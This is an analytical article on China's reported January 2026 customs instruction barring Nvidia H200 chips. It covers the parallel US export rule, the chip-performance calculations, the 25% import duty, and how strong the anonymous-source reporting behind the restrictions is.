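# China's January 2026 order barring Nvidia H200 chips at the border

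## The H200, the American export rule and China's chip orders

In mid-January 2026 Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the H200, an artificial intelligence (AI) chip from the American company Nvidia, was not allowed to enter China, according to three people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Officials also called Chinese technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. The Chinese government published no order and gave no reason. It acted in the same week that the US Commerce Department opened a legal route for selling the H200 to Chinese customers.

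### What the H200 can do

Developers use chips like the H200 to train AI models on data and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Training is usually limited by how much arithmetic the chip can do per second, while inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the chip's memory and its processors. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that warned against large sales, makes this distinction and concludes that a shortage of processing power limits a country's ability to train large models.

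The H200 came out in 2024 as the best chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. It was no longer Nvidia's strongest chip when the dispute began, but it was far from obsolete. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress reported that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI computing clusters mainly used Hopper chips. It also estimated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost.

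On paper, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese chip. The gap in use was probably wider. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who found that the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, an earlier chip with the same processing power as the H200 but slower memory.

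In China, Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell the H20, a Hopper chip weakened to fit American export limits. News reports put the H200 at "roughly six times" the H20's performance. American regulators compare chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter, less precise numbers.

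A full definition stands in the annex to a tariff proclamation of 14 January 2026, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The basic unit there is the multiply-accumulate operation, D = A × B + C, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this count, because manufacturers' data sheets treat each such operation as two, and then multiplies by the bit length. Anyone starting from a data sheet can therefore leave out the doubling:

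TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

NVIDIA lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic because many of the values are zero. Under the White House annex, TPP must be calculated from the figure for dense matrices, in which the chip skips nothing. The H200's dense figure is half as large, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368.

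| | H200 | H20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 6.7 |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 | 6.7 |
| Memory | 141 GB | 96 GB | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 1.2 |

The "roughly six times" figure is sound, if a little low, for processing power, but the H200 has only 20% more memory bandwidth than the H20. Chinese companies that wanted chips for inference could already use the H20, which was fairly close to the H200 for that purpose. The H200 was a much larger improvement for companies that wanted to train models.

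### The American rule of January 2026

Before 2018, American licensing policy let firms across the semiconductor industry sell a range of products in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The policy has since tightened considerably. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes several rounds of rules since 2022 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports. To comply with the 2022 rules, Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with lower bandwidth, for Chinese customers. When BIS extended the controls to the H800 in late 2023, Nvidia made the H20.

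In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 as well. Three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, it said it would license them, but Chinese authorities blocked the H20 in practice from around August.

President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China if 25% of the revenue went to the US government, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the corresponding rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later.

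The rule changed how officials judged applications to export such chips to China, but it did not license any sales. Officials had previously applied a "presumption of denial", meaning that they would refuse an application unless the applicant gave them strong reason not to. They would now judge applications case by case, provided that the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. If the regulators had counted sparse operations, its TPP would have been 31,664, which is over the limit. The rule also names the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, as one that qualifies.

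An exporter must meet many further conditions, several of which protect American buyers. It must certify that its sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up manufacturing capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. The total processing performance shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of what American customers received of the same product between its launch and the application date.

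The rule allows exports of about 850,000 chips, based on figures in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper starts from an estimated two million H200s sold worldwide and assumes that 85% of them, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. The cap is half that number. Because the calculation rests on outside estimates of Nvidia's sales, it could be some way off, but the cap was unlikely to grow much, since American buyers had by then largely moved on to newer chips. CNAS also points out that the administration could change the rule or approve exports above the cap at any time.

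Under the security conditions, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. It must also describe the physical security at the customer's site and obtain an account of how the customer screens its own clients. Because a cloud company can rent out a chip without moving it, the exporter must list the intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It must also verify that a cloud provider will not give models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

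Finally, an independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a representative sample from a batch to confirm that the chips' processing power, memory and connection speeds match the exporter's declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

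### How the 25% charge works

The BIS rule contains no fee. The US Constitution restricts taxes on exports, which made it awkward to collect a quarter of the revenue from the chips as exports, so the administration taxed them when they entered the United States.

The contract manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. A chip shipped directly from there to China would still face the presumption of denial, because the easier review covers only exports from the United States. The testing requirement also means that the chip must enter the United States. The proclamation of 14 January imposes a 25% duty on that import under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons.

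The duty covers only chips in two bands of performance, and the H200 falls in the band with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and some other domestic uses are exempt. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the result as a tariff on chips intended for any customer outside the United States. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, which is known as drawback, but the White House ruled that out here, so an exporter who pays the duty on entry, has the chips tested and ships them abroad cannot get the money back.

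The duty only roughly matches the share of revenue that Trump had announced, because it is a percentage of the chips' value when they enter the United States, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. On a chip valued at $27,000, the price Nvidia was reportedly quoting, the duty would be $6,750.

### Orders before the ban

Chinese companies ordered H200s before the paperwork was complete. On 31 December 2025, Reuters reported in *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) that, according to people familiar with the matter, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, with most of the orders coming from large internet companies. Nvidia had settled on a price of around $27,000 per chip, varying with volume and each customer's terms, so two million chips would cost about $54 billion.

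Nvidia could not have delivered that many chips quickly. It held 700,000 in stock, about 100,000 of them GH200s, which join a Hopper chip to an Nvidia general-purpose processor. At the same price, the whole stock was worth about $19 billion. Nvidia had approached TSMC about producing the other 1.3 million chips. One source expected production to start in the second quarter of 2026.

The price helps explain the rush. A module of eight H200s was to cost about 1.5 million yuan, compared with roughly 1.2 million for eight H20s when those were still on sale. Buyers would pay 25% more for 6.7 times the processing power. Chinese buyers could already find such modules on the unofficial market despite the American controls, but intermediaries there were asking more than 1.75 million yuan. Reuters also cited a *South China Morning Post* report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about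 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the Chinese government allowed H200 sales.

The $54 billion figure is a rough estimate that multiplies an order count from anonymous sources by an approximate price, and the orders predate the American rule and its cap. If CNAS's estimate is about right, the cap would have admitted 850,000 chips, well under half of the number ordered and worth some $23 billion. New production faced a further obstacle because the H200 and the Blackwell chips depend on the same TSMC manufacturing process, and CNAS doubted that any exporter could credibly certify that chips made for China took no capacity from American customers. Under the rule, Nvidia had the best chance of supplying the 700,000 chips already in stock.

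### Two governments, two permissions

Even those chips needed the consent of both governments. Nvidia needed an export licence from BIS, which decided after consulting other agencies. The Chinese customer needed import approval, meaning permission to buy the chip and bring it into mainland China. Getting one permission did not guarantee the other. Even after a chip had been licensed, had passed its laboratory test and the duty on it had been paid, it could still be stopped at a Chinese port, and the exporter could then not claim a refund of the duty, known as drawback.

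In December, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to deliver a first 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips by the Lunar New Year in mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*. One of the report's sources said that "the whole plan is contingent on government approval". Chinese officials held emergency meetings about the H200 that month but had not approved any shipments by the end of the year.

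China's General Administration of Customs clears or refuses goods at the border, so it can stop a chip even if a buyer and seller have agreed on a sale. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state's economic planning agency. Both have an interest in what Chinese companies buy and in how the country's own chipmakers fare. None of the three bodies had replied to Reuters' questions about the January instructions by the time it published. Reuters' sources attributed the border instruction to the customs authorities but did not identify which officials had summoned the technology companies.

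## What was reported between 7 and 16 January 2026

The first news that Chinese officials were holding back purchases of the H200 came on 7 January. By the time Reuters reported the customs instruction on 14 January, the technology news site The Information had published two stories about limits on buying the chip. On 16 January the *Financial Times* reported that parts makers had stopped work. All of these stories cite anonymous sources. Later coverage often merges them into a single "ban", although The Information's stories were about purchases and the instruction Reuters reported was about imports.

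### The request to pause orders

On Wednesday 7 January, The Information reported that China had told technology companies to halt their H200 orders. According to Reuters' summary of the story, *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, officials made the request that week to keep companies from stockpiling American chips while the government considered whether to allow access to the H200, and on what conditions. The Information also reported that the government would probably require companies to buy domestic AI chips.

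The story relied on two people familiar with the matter. Carroll (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's chips are back in China?* that The Information did not name the companies or say how broad the request was.

Other outlets reported further details from the same story. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing tells companies to pause H200 purchases* describes the halt as temporary and says several server makers had already placed non-refundable orders with Nvidia that they could not change. Nvidia was preparing a shipment of 82,000 chips to arrive by mid-February, slightly more than Reuters had reported in December. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that officials were considering a quota requiring H200 buyers to also buy a set percentage of domestic chips.

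Within a day, Reuters' *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say* cited its own source, who confirmed that officials had asked some companies to pause their H200 orders. The source also said regulators were still deciding how many domestic chips each customer would have to buy alongside its H200s. Reuters credited The Information with reporting the pause first.

According to The Decoder, Bloomberg reported on 8 January that China expected to approve H200 imports as soon as that quarter. Companies would be allowed to buy the chip for commercial use, but the military, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure would not. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 chips, which would cost each company at least $5.4 billion at Nvidia's reported price. Bloomberg's report and The Information's could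 both be true, because officials could pause orders in January and still approve them by March.

### "Special circumstances" and university research

The Information's second story, on Tuesday 13 January, described a stricter policy. The government had told some companies that week that it would approve H200 purchases only under special circumstances, such as university research. Reuters' *China limits Nvidia chip purchases to special circumstances, Information reports* attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of the situation. Officials had issued a "deliberately vague" directive to buy the chips only when "necessary", and they planned to call in more companies to give them the directive. The Information did not know whether those companies would be told anything new.

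On 7 January companies had to wait for a decision. A week later they apparently had to show that they needed the chips. This resembles a plan the *Financial Times* had reported earlier, which, according to Carroll, would have made buyers explain why they needed Nvidia's hardware rather than Huawei's Ascend chips or other domestic ones.

No outlet reported a test for what counted as necessary. A company that wanted to train a large model could argue that no domestic chip would do the job as well, a standard that most large internet companies would have met. Officials could also have meant that a buyer must show that it had tried domestic chips and failed, or that its project served a national purpose. The Decoder thought the vagueness was probably intentional, because it left officials room to loosen the restriction if Chinese AI models fell behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing reportedly limiting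 H200 purchases to those with ‘special circumstances’* concluded that the government would decide case by case which applications qualified.

The research exception was almost as unclear. Reuters' summary gave university research as one example of a special circumstance, while Tom's Hardware wrote that only university research laboratories were likely to get the chips. In its own story the next day, Reuters described The Information's example more precisely as research and development "conducted in partnerships at universities". A company such as ByteDance might meet that condition by working with a university, but it could not buy the chips if only university laboratories were allowed to.

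One source also told Reuters that officials were still discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development. The Information had reported that the government would approve purchases for university research, so either officials had told different companies different things or they had not settled the exception when they first mentioned it. Neither outlet reported how many chips a research project could buy, which agency would approve the purchase, or whether a company could sell products built on models from such a project.

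### The customs instruction

On 14 January, Reuters reported the instruction to customs agents, citing three people briefed on the matter. It also reported meetings with technology companies on Tuesday 13 January, citing two of those people and another source, so it seems to have had four sources in all. One of them said the officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", but that this might change.

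The purchase limit was already public when Reuters published. Reuters added the date of the meetings and its own sources for what officials had told the companies. The customs instruction was new, and Reuters appears to have reported it first. The Information also ran an article on the entry ban, but its website labels its two earlier stories about purchases "Exclusive" and not this one.

Officials gave the purchase instruction to buyers and allowed necessary purchases. The customs instruction applied to the chips themselves, and Reuters reported no exceptions. Taken literally, it would have blocked even chips that a university had government approval to buy, unless someone told customs to let them through. Only the purchase instruction could have stopped a Chinese company from installing H200s in a data centre abroad, because those chips would not pass through Chinese customs. Reuters did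 not report whether officials meant the instruction to cover them.

Reuters' sources could not say whether the instructions amounted to a formal ban or a temporary measure, because the authorities had given them no indication. The *China* entry in Global Trade Alert, a database of trade restrictions, is dated 14 January and lists the legal instrument as unclear. It records "No" for whether the government announced the measure as temporary, but the government had not announced it as permanent either. Two weeks later the government approved the first H200 purchases, by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026).

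Reuters also could not establish whether the directives applied to existing orders or only to new ones. This mattered because Chinese companies had already ordered far more chips than Nvidia could deliver. A restriction on new orders alone would have had little effect on deliveries in 2026. If it covered existing orders too, Nvidia could lose nearly all the business it had expected. The customs instruction, as Reuters' sources described it, did not distinguish between existing and new orders.

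The Commerce Department announced the American rule on 13 January in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Chinese officials met the companies on the same date, but Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in January, so the Chinese working day ends before the American one begins. Unless the meetings ran late into the night, the officials gave their instructions before the rule came out, although many accounts present the instructions as a response to it. The officials had known since Trump's December announcement that a rule of this kind was coming.

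### Who the "customs agents" were

In English, "customs agent" can mean either a government officer who inspects goods at the border or a private broker who files import declarations for companies. Reuters did not explain which it meant, and other outlets chose different readings. Braun wrote in *H200 in China*, a German trade-press article in English translation, that the authorities had instructed "border officials".

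The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle published a Chinese version of the Reuters story on the same day, *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境* (德正, 2026). It uses the term 报关人员, which means people who file customs declarations and so points to brokers. But the article credits Reuters for its information and follows the Reuters story closely. The writer had to translate an ambiguous English term and may have known no more than other readers about whom the authorities had told.

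Two other accounts also suggest that customs contacted people outside the government. On 15 January, *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported that server makers and technology companies were understood to have received a customs notice telling them to halt H200 imports. MLex did not describe its sources. *China Blocks Nvidia H200 Imports Days After US Approval* (2026), a post on the site of the software vendor Fintool, says that customs in the southern port city of Shenzhen told logistics companies on 14 January that it could not accept clearance applications for the H200. Fintool does not give a source for this claim, which is too weak to rely on alone.

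Together these accounts make it somewhat more likely that customs warned brokers than that officers turned shipments back. Either method would keep the chips out, but officers generally turn back a shipment after someone has declared it, which creates a record of the refusal. If customs warned the brokers, they would not file a declaration, and the restriction could work for months without a recorded refusal.

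The Shenzhen detail also raises the possibility that Reuters' sources had heard about an instruction from a single customs office. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong and is an obvious route for electronics, so the people affected could mistake a local instruction there for a national one. Reuters attributed the instruction to "Chinese customs authorities" without naming an office.

### The parts makers

On Friday 16 January the *Financial Times*, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported the first commercial consequence. Makers of essential H200 components had paused manufacturing after moves to stop the chips from entering China, according to *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), an account of the story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The only component it mentions is the printed circuit board, which holds the chips and carries power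 and signals between them.

Nvidia had begun to increase production in December, after Trump indicated he would permit sales. It expected more than one million orders from Chinese customers, the two people said, and its suppliers had been working around the clock to prepare for deliveries as early as March.

Reuters' sources had counted about twice as many orders in December. Nvidia may have expected some to fall through, or the two outlets' sources may have had different information. Even one million chips would have exceeded CNAS's estimate of the American cap.

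The March date is also later than the mid-February target Reuters had reported. Nvidia planned to fill its first orders from stock, so the parts makers may have been preparing for a later batch.

The *Financial Times* reported that customs officials were blocking shipments, while Reuters had described only an instruction. It is doubtful that officials had turned back any licensed H200s by then. Carroll reports that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on 6 January that the US government was still working on the licence applications. The new American rule, with its laboratory tests, took effect only the day before the *Financial Times* story appeared. The parts makers were probably reacting to the news that the chips would not get in.

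The suppliers' pause is still useful evidence, because a supplier that stops a production line gives up revenue and would have had little reason to do so over a rumour it did not believe. However, only the *Financial Times* had sources for the story, and Reuters' *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* states that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Neither Reuters nor Report names any of the suppliers or gives the number of chips affected.

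The story became more plausible in early March, when the *Financial Times* reported, again citing two people, that Nvidia itself had stopped producing H200s for China. According to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*, Nvidia had moved the TSMC capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. This was a larger step than the January pause, which involved only outside parts makers.

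### The dispute over advance payment

On 8 January Reuters reported that Nvidia had shifted to its customers the financial risk that the chips they ordered could not enter China. Two people briefed on the matter said Nvidia was requiring full payment in advance for H200s, and that customers could not cancel an order, ask for a refund or change the configuration afterwards. One of them added that in special circumstances a customer could offer commercial insurance or pledge assets as collateral.

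The same person said Nvidia had asked Chinese customers for advance payment before but had sometimes accepted a deposit instead. It had become stricter because it was unclear whether Chinese regulators would let the H200 in. Nvidia had reason to be careful because it had written down $5.5 billion of inventory in 2025, when the Trump administration suddenly stopped its H20 sales. Full advance payment for the planned first shipment of 82,000 H200s would have put about $2.2 billion of customers' money at risk.

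Nvidia denied on 13 January that it required upfront payment for H200 chips. *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (Lee and Mo, 2026) quotes the company's statement to Reuters that it "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive". A spokesperson also wrote in an email, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia fires back at rumors it will require upfront payment from clients*, "We do not require upfront payment". The Information claimed that server makers had placed non-refundable orders. According to The Decoder, Nvidia replied that it did not take payment for undelivered orders.

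Nvidia's statement that customers would never pay for products they did not receive would allow for advance payment, if Nvidia refunded the money when delivery failed. The sentence in the email rules out even refundable advance payment, which directly contradicts Reuters' sources. Nvidia did not deny in either statement that customers might be unable to cancel an order, and a customer can be bound to an order before paying for it. Nvidia's denial would then be consistent with The Information's account of the server makers, but not with Reuters' account of full payment.

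The claim that Nvidia demanded full payment remains disputed. Lee and Mo repeated the original claims alongside Nvidia's denial, and Reuters did not publish a contract or invoice to settle the matter. Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring customers, but its denial was a specific, on-the-record statement that its Chinese customers could check against their own paperwork.

### Official responses

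Chinese officials neither confirmed nor denied the restrictions. After the story of 7 January, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in the United States, told Reuters that China was "committed to basing its national development on its own strengths". Liu said China was also willing to maintain dialogue and cooperation to keep global supply chains stable, but did not mention the orders. The Ministry of Commerce and MIIT did not immediately return calls that Reuters made outside business hours. On 13 January the embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters about the "special circumstances" story.

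Foreign reporters could have asked about the customs instruction at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's regular press conferences. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2026* (2026), contains no question about the H200. The next day the French news agency AFP asked about Trump's decision to approve sales and take 25% of them. Mao answered only that China had made its position on American chip exports and tariffs clear "more than once" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 15, 2026*, 2026). The question was about American policy, so her answer is not evidence of what Chinese customs had done.

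*【双语】外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2026年1月16日)* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026), the transcript of the following day's briefing, has no question about the chip either. AFP raised the subject again on 29 January, when it asked the ministry to confirm reports that China had approved its first H200 purchases. Guo Jiakun, another spokesperson, replied that the ministry had responded on multiple occasions and referred the reporter to "competent authorities", which he did not name (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2026*, 2026). Because the ministry did not confirm even good news for Nvidia, its earlier silence is hard to read as either an admission or a denial.

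State media gave a slight hint of reluctance. On the morning of 14 January, the *Global Times* article *Washington reportedly conditionally eases Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026) covered the new American rule and quoted a Chinese expert who said it remained to be seen whether Chinese companies would accept the chips. This doubt was odd given the two million reported orders, though the expert's remark was not a government position.

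Nvidia commented publicly on payment and demand, but not on the Chinese instructions. It declined to comment on The Information's first story, Carroll reports, and did not reply to Reuters about the customs instruction. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said on 6 January that he did not expect a formal announcement from Beijing. He argued that purchase orders would show approval, because customers would place them only if they were able to. Orders soon proved a weak sign of approval, because Chinese companies had placed theirs by the end of December and within days officials were telling some of them to stop.

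### How strong the evidence is

The number of anonymous sources is only a rough guide to reliability, because the same person may have spoken to two outlets and several people may have heard the same second-hand account.

| Claim | First reported by | Sources | Support from other outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials asked companies to pause orders | The Information, 7 January | 2 | Reuters, 8 January: 1 source |
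| Companies should buy only when necessary | The Information, 13 January | 2 | Reuters, 14 January: 3 sources |
| Officials would allow purchases for university research | The Information, 13 January | 2 | Reuters: 1 source, who said exemptions were under discussion |
| Customs would not admit the H200 | Reuters, 14 January | 3 | MLex, 15 January: sources not described |
| Parts makers paused production | *Financial Times*, 16 January | 2 | None |
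| Nvidia required full payment in advance | Reuters, 8 January | 2 | None; Nvidia denied it |

The instruction to buy only when necessary is the best supported. The Information and Reuters each reported it from their own sources, and both used the same key word. Reuters's sources also gave a date for the meetings, which they could not have taken from The Information's story as Reuters summarised it. The earlier request to pause orders is nearly as well supported.

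The customs instruction is also well supported, though less so. Reuters' three sources had been "briefed on the matter", which does not establish that any of them received the instruction directly. MLex provides some separate support, and the *Financial Times* assumes that the border was closed to the chip. Customs probably gave such an instruction, but its exact wording, its recipients and whether it applied at every port remain uncertain.

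Officials had probably considered the research exception, but there is no good evidence that they had turned it into a working rule by mid-January. The supplier pause is plausible, but only one outlet reported it. The claim about advance payment is the weakest of the six because it is the only one that a named company has denied.

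## The view that Beijing was protecting Chinese chipmakers

According to TradingPedia's (2026) summary of a Reuters story from 14 January, the sources did not know whether Chinese officials had acted to keep the chip out, help Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in talks with Washington. Most American officials who have since spoken publicly say the Chinese government wanted to reserve Chinese demand for Chinese chips and depend less on American ones.

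### Who holds this view

A month before the order, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, told Bloomberg that China was turning down the H200 because "they want semiconductor independence" and wanted to "prop up and subsidize Huawei" (republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the Chinese government was trying to keep companies' investment "focused on their own domestic industry", according to Reuters' *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. In May the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said Chinese officials sometimes felt that the American lead in AI chips "can stop their own growth". World Trade Scanner's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* quotes Greer's remark and Trump's statement that the Chinese "want to try to develop their own".

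Two things weaken these statements as evidence. Sacks was relying on a news story, which he later identified as a *Financial Times* report that Chinese buyers would have to justify their purchases. All four men also served an administration that had approved the sales, so they had a reason to blame Chinese policy rather than American conditions when the sales did not happen.

The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported a plan to let some of the biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s. It wrote that officials had until then withheld permission "out of protection for domestic chipmakers", but did not attribute that motive to either person.

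Chinese publications made the case for protection openly. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, which Wang and Delach wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews Chinese state media and policy commentary. Some commentators wanted China to buy H200s because a shortage of computing power was holding back its AI companies. Others objected that the United States could cut off the supply again, as it had with the H20 in April 2025, and that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when they needed them. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued that temporarily loosening American controls could not restore trust. A columnist quoted by Asia Times described the Chinese approach as enduring "short‑term pain while accelerating development of core technologies".

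Articles like these show that the idea was respectable in China, but not that it motivated the officials who instructed customs. Several of the articles Wang and Delach cite also date from the summer of 2025 and are about the H20.

### How imports could hold back a Chinese chipmaker

Developers run their models on AI chips through the chipmaker's software platform, which is CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei. Code written for one must be adapted to run on the other. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours chip sales to China, warns that switching can cause costly delays. Developers who have switched once may therefore not want to switch back.

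Suppose a Chinese internet company can buy 100,000 H200s. Its engineers already have code that works with CUDA, so they can use the chips at once and have little reason to adapt that code to Huawei's CANN. The company spends about $2.7 billion with Nvidia at the reported price, some of which might have gone to Huawei. Huawei also loses the fault reports that a customer running large models on thousands of its chips would have sent, and fewer engineers learn CANN and write tools for it. The next company to consider Huawei finds fewer tools and experienced engineers, so it has a stronger reason to buy from Nvidia too.

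If officials restrict imports, the same process can work in Huawei's favour. Companies that cannot get H200s have to adapt their software for Huawei's chips, and once they have, they may stay with Huawei even if Nvidia's chips become available again. A restriction of a year or two could therefore have a lasting effect. Economists call this the infant-industry argument, in which a government shelters a new industry until it has enough experience to compete.

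American supporters of the sales relied on the same reasoning. ITIF wanted to use Chinese demand for the H200 to "keep China on the hook". Sacks said that selling "lagging" chips was meant to take market share from Huawei. American officials had been explaining this strategy in public for months, and Sacks said the Chinese government had probably "figured that out".

The claim that each H200 takes a sale from a Chinese chipmaker is the argument's weak point. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, it loses no revenue when a customer buys from Nvidia too. Nori Chiou, an investment director quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*, said in December that Chinese demand exceeded local production. Chiou also put the H200's computing performance at two to three times that of the best Chinese chips, a wider gap than the data sheets show.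 The software part of the argument holds even during a shortage, because engineers who have H200s will still write for CUDA, but the revenue part would apply only once Chinese output had grown.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, suggested a version of this view that allows for the shortage of Chinese chips. In August 2025, commenting on the H20 in another Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), he said officials appeared to be using regulatory uncertainty to create a "captive market" large enough to absorb Huawei's supply, while still letting companies buy H20s to meet the rest of their needs. Officials could do this without blocking every American chip, as long as American chips were scarce or uncertain enough that all the Chinese chips sold.

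### The H20 in summer 2025

The January order followed several months of Chinese action against other Nvidia chips that the United States had allowed, starting with the H20. On 15 July 2025, as the Trump administration was reopening sales, Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* reports that some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, and notes that talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, when Britain forced the drug trade on China.

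The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then worked with the NDRC and MIIT to reduce purchases. According to Notebookcheck, within a week the regulator had used informal "window guidance" to tell companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new H20 orders on security grounds.

The regulator made its security complaint public on 31 July, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, or hidden ways to access or control the chip. The statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cites American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to include location tracking. It also cites unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control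 them remotely.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the regulator had not opened a formal cybersecurity review. It had opened one on the American memory-chip maker Micron in 2023, and when Micron failed the review, some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products.

Bloomberg reported that by mid-August officials had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The notices did not ban the chip outright. In some of them, officials asked companies why they bought H20s instead of Chinese chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found security problems. The question about need closely resembles the instruction five months later to buy H200s only when necessary.

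The Information then reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Nvidia had told some component suppliers to suspend work on the H20. An informal instruction to buyers had been enough to stop production, with no published ban and no reported block on imports at the border.

Security was probably not the only motive, because the pressure to buy Chinese chips began before the allegations. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials were urging companies to choose Chinese chips over the H20. The government had also introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 did not meet.

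In the H20 case, a named regulator publicly raised a specific complaint with Nvidia, but no agency acknowledged any action against the H200 in January. The reported H20 measures targeted buyers, while officials reportedly told customs not to admit the H200 at all.

### The RTX Pro 6000D and the customs checks

Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025 as another chip weak enough to sell in China under American rules. It was designed for workstations, but companies could also use it for AI. In September the cyberspace regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing it and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had said they would buy tens of thousands.

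The safer reading is that this instruction to stop buying Nvidia chips covered just the RTX Pro 6000D, the only one Bloomberg's sources named. Some accounts say it covered every Nvidia AI chip. The *Financial Times* originally used the word "all" but then removed it, according to a correction in Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The newspaper nevertheless wrote in October that the instruction had covered "all Nvidia products".

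This instruction was clearer than the one in January: it plainly covered existing orders, and no outlet reported an exception for necessary purchases.

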